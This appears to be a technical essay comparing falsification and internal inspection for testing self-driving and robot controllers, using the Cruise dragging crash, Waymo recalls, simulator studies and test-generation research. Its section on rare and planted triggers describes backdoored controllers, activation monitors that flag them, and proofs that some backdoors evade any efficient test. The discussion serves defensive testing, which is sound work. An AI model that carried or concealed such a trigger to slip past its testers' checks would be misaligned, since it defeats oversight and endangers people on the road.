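A falsifier reports only violations of the requirements that testers wrote, so someone can still be hurt in a run that satisfies all of them. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

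Pulling over was a safety feature, but the software had classified the impact as a side collision and had not detected the person under the car. According to Koopman, the technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, so the car seems to have done what it was designed to do.

A requirement to always keep some distance from pedestrians would not have captured the dragging. Its robustness depends only on the smallest distance, which the car reached on first impact, so a car that then stayed still would get the same score as one that dragged the person. This requirement does capture the difference:

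always (if the car hits a person, its speed stays below 0.1 mph from 2 to 60 seconds later)

The Cruise run would have a robustness of 0.1 − 7.7 = −7.6. The rule is easy to write after the crash, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. Cruise staff used the term "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact.

The crash is not evidence that Cruise's tests missed the problem. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, published by Cruise (2024), did not cover the company's safety processes. Cruise's recall notice for 950 vehicles, as quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the fault as pulling over when the car should have stayed where it was.

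Requirements can also conflict. Waymo's driverless cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as obstructing it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. A falsifier that checked only for obstruction would have scored this as good behaviour. Waymo found the first known case by monitoring cars on the road. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles and reports 12 citations and no collisions, but does not discuss earlier tests.

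Inspection needs no written requirement, but someone still has to recognise when an internal state is dangerous. In April 2026 a Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down but still drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An inspector who checked only whether the car had detected the water would have found nothing wrong.

Inspection might help more with the failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On one day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to the filing, the cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or they may have prioritised avoiding other hazards. A reliable internal record of what each car recognised could show which explanation is correct.

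Testers can turn each incident into a new requirement and test every later release against it. They can also add general alarms that don't require anyone to foresee the situation. The Cruise car stopped when its software detected that a wheel was spinning abnormally, although the software never identified the cause. Without that check, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

### Failures that appear only on the road, or only in the simulator

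Simulation can produce failures that may not happen on a real road, and can miss some that do. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured both kinds of error on a test track. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and had to turn right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

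Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. The team chose seven tests and repeated them on the track with a dummy.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation and track agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%. The five unsafe runs in the first row included a collision. In the one unsafe run that simulation had not predicted, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. With only eight runs in the first row, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, even if those runs were independent.

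Some of the disagreement came from the track, not the simulator. An operator had to start the dummy by hand, and in one test the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Fremont and colleagues therefore reran the simulations with the timings measured on the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at the worst point, on a measure that counts a metre and a second as one unit each. Roughly, a safe result in simulation guarantees safety on the track only if its margin is larger than this gap. The largest margin in the seven simulated tests was 3.45 metres, so none of them guaranteed safety on the track.

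Simulated tests can also be flaky, meaning that the same test can give different results each time it is run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel computation among the causes. Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its driving tests were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky.

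If a scenario fails in 20% of its runs, a search that simulates it once will miss the failure 80% of the time. Running it five times would catch the failure 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) but require five times as much simulation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running tests in two simulators and trusting only the results they agree on. This should reduce false alarms, but it can discard real failures that only the better simulator reproduces. Sorokin and colleagues' simple simulator, for example, missed many failures that appeared in CARLA.

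Simulated images can cause false alarms too. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with similar stretches of real video and compared the errors of their three steering networks on each pair. For two networks, the average errors differed by no more than 2.5° in over 95% of the pairs. For the third, Chauffeur, this was true of only 66.3%, and in all the other pairs the error was larger on the simulated images. Chauffeur may depend too much on the texture of real photographs.

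Inspection can use recordings from the real vehicle instead of a simulator. Fremont and colleagues replayed Apollo's logs after the track tests and found that the car had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning failures, in which Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. They examined the outputs of Apollo's modules, not its activations, and only after the failures had happened.

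### Counterexamples that could not occur

A counterexample can be useless because its input could never occur or its expected output is wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five tools that alter images until a classifier makes a mistake. They call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images. The researchers also asked 220 people to label the images.

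The results were worst for photographs of house numbers. Every test started from a picture of a 5, and the tools treated the altered picture as still showing a 5.

| Tool | What it alters | Valid, according to people | Valid images that still showed a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The input to an image generator | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The inner layers of an image generator | 81% | 46% |
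| DeepJanus | The outline of the digit | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the valid images kept their label. Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but in one case people saw a 1 when the image was labeled as a different digit. If the classifier also answered 1, the tool counted that correct answer as an error.

Automated checks can filter out some invalid images. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested, which use autoencoders to spot unfamiliar images, matched human judgments 78% of the time. They accepted all of Sinvad's altered photographs of everyday objects, while people accepted 60%, and they rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, while people accepted 61%.

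These were image classifiers, but a steering network has the same problem if a tester changes the image and expects the same steering angle. Closed-loop falsification avoids much of this problem because it evaluates where the car goes, not each output. The tester still has to exclude impossible situations. Ul Haq and colleagues describe each scenario by 32 attributes and add rules about which combinations are allowed. For example, the car cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour on a steep, curved road.

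Inspecting recorded runs avoids invalid inputs, but when researchers alter activations, for example by clamping a feature above its highest recorded strength, they may create a state that no camera image could produce. The robot's reaction to that state may never occur in normal use.

### Rare and planted triggers

Some controllers behave normally except on a very small set of inputs. This flaw can arise by accident, or someone can plant it during training, in which case it is called a backdoor. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of an insider who trains a car to ignore stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby.

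If the trigger takes up a share q of the input space, the chance that n random simulations hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq, when nq is small

If each random simulation has a one-in-a-million chance (q) of hitting the trigger, 1,500 simulations have a 0.15% chance of hitting it at least once. A 50% chance requires about 693,000 simulations, or 240 days on one machine at 30 seconds each. A guided search does better only if robustness falls as the input gets closer to the trigger. It may not, because a backdoored controller may behave normally until the trigger is complete.

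*PolicyCleanse* (2022) searches directly for triggers in agents that play two-player games, where an opponent's moves can act as the trigger. According to Vyas and colleagues, it trains an opponent to imitate possible triggers, but it requires too much computation and is too specialised for wider use.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. In 1,000 episodes without the backdoor's trigger, a backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time, so ordinary tests would not have distinguished them. An activation monitor learned the normal range of 64 neurons from 10,000 clean episodes and raised an alarm when too many activations fell outside their ranges. The best version, which had no information about what the trigger looked like, flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it.

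That result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared nine versions of the monitor at many alarm thresholds on episodes that contained the trigger. A real defender would not have such episodes to help choose a version and threshold. False alarms would also be a problem if triggers were rare. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, the monitor would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one. The monitor also cannot warn of a trigger before it appears.

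Other methods try to judge a network before anyone uses it. In TrojAI, a US government competition, entrants build detectors using many example networks, some with backdoors. Vyas and colleagues object that few users would have the resources to train so many examples for a system such as a self-driving car.

No test can find every backdoor, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove two results about classifiers:

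- Anyone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered version cannot find a single input on which they differ, because doing so would be as hard as forging a digital signature.
- For certain simple networks built on random features, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

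In a network with the second kind of backdoor, every input has a close neighbour that gets a different answer. An efficient verifier that could always certify clean networks as resistant to small input changes would expose the backdoored ones, so no such verifier can exist for these networks.

The first result covers any classifier, but the second covers only particular training methods and has not been extended to the deep networks that usually steer cars and robots. Neither result addresses closed-loop control. An attacker who needs a precise, tiny change to the input would probably struggle to produce it through a real camera, unless they also controlled the camera's data.

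Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not rely on finding the backdoor. A buyer can demand proof that the seller ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers. The buyer can also add random noise to every input, which works if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, and too much noise makes the network useless. A little extra training is unreliable because the first kind of backdoor can survive it.

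### Failures that need the closed loop

Tests on stored images missed most of the failures that Ul Haq and colleagues found when their steering networks drove a simulated car. Across the three networks, the car drifted too far from the lane centre in 224 of 270 runs, and the test on stored images had flagged only 74 of those (33%). Of the test's 76 alarms, 74 were correct, but the networks failed so often that even random alarms would usually have been correct.

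The result depends partly on the 2.5° limit for stored images. Ul Haq and colleagues chose this limit because an error of that size takes a car about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car would travel twice as far in that time and end up about 2 metres off course, so the limit is lenient for faster roads.

The rate of disagreement also varied with the choice of scenarios. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study, used 50 scenarios instead of 90. For Chauffeur, the two tests disagreed on 34% of them, a much smaller share than in the later version.

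Stored images would still save time if testers knew when to trust them. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the two tests usually agree. They collected results from more than 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours of simulation. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%, and they concluded that stored images could not replace any of the closed-loop tests.

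The same limit applies to inspection if researchers study only activations from stored images. A run-time monitor avoids this limit because it reads the network while the network is in control.

### Quantities without a name

An inspector who searches for named concepts can miss a failure that none of the names describes. The Cruise car's software last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. While the car dragged her, her feet and lower legs were visible on a camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the car as having in essence forgotten her. Searching the car's list of tracked objects for a pedestrian at that point would have turned up none.

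More names help only if somebody chooses the right ones, as MIND's mostly wrong diagnoses suggest.

A detector doesn't need names for what it detects if it only has to flag that something is unusual. Before the impact, the Cruise car braked because its software had detected something in the road ahead, though it had not identified the object. The lava monitor also needed no description of the trigger. But this kind of monitor cannot identify what is wrong, and it will miss a flaw present in all the normal runs it learned from. For example, the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level would have looked normal, because the coin was always there in training.

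Falsification can find a failure without anyone naming its cause, because it checks the outcome. In the tests of Boeing's taxiing network, varying the time of day and the clouds exposed the shadow problem, although nobody had listed shadows as a variable. But the search has to vary something that affects the cause. Varying the track study's three numbers could never have produced the Cruise crash, because the study's scenario had no second car to hit the pedestrian.

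### The types of failure compared

| Type of failure | Falsification | Internal inspection | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that no requirement forbids | Misses it until somebody writes the requirement | Finds it only if somebody recognises the internal state as dangerous | Cruise crash, as Koopman reconstructs it |
| Failure absent from the simulator | Misses it without track or road tests | Can look for it in recordings from the real system | One unsafe track run in 15 for tests that were safe in simulation (Fremont and colleagues) |
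| False alarm from an invalid input | Common when tools alter images, less so in closed loop with rules on scenarios | Avoids it on recorded inputs, but not when researchers set activations by hand | 38% of valid house-number images kept their label (Riccio and Tonella) |
| Rare or planted trigger | Rarely finds it unless robustness falls nearby | Can often detect it once it appears, but some backdoors stay hidden even from someone with the weights | Grid-world monitor (Vyas and colleagues) and proofs for classifiers (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
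| Failure that needs the closed loop | Finds it well | Can detect it during operation, but often misses it on stored data | Stored images revealed 33% of closed-loop failures (Ul Haq and colleagues) |
| Cause without a name | Can find the failure if the search varies something related to the cause | Can notice that something is unusual, but not explain it | Shadow in the taxiing tests, and MIND's wrong diagnoses |
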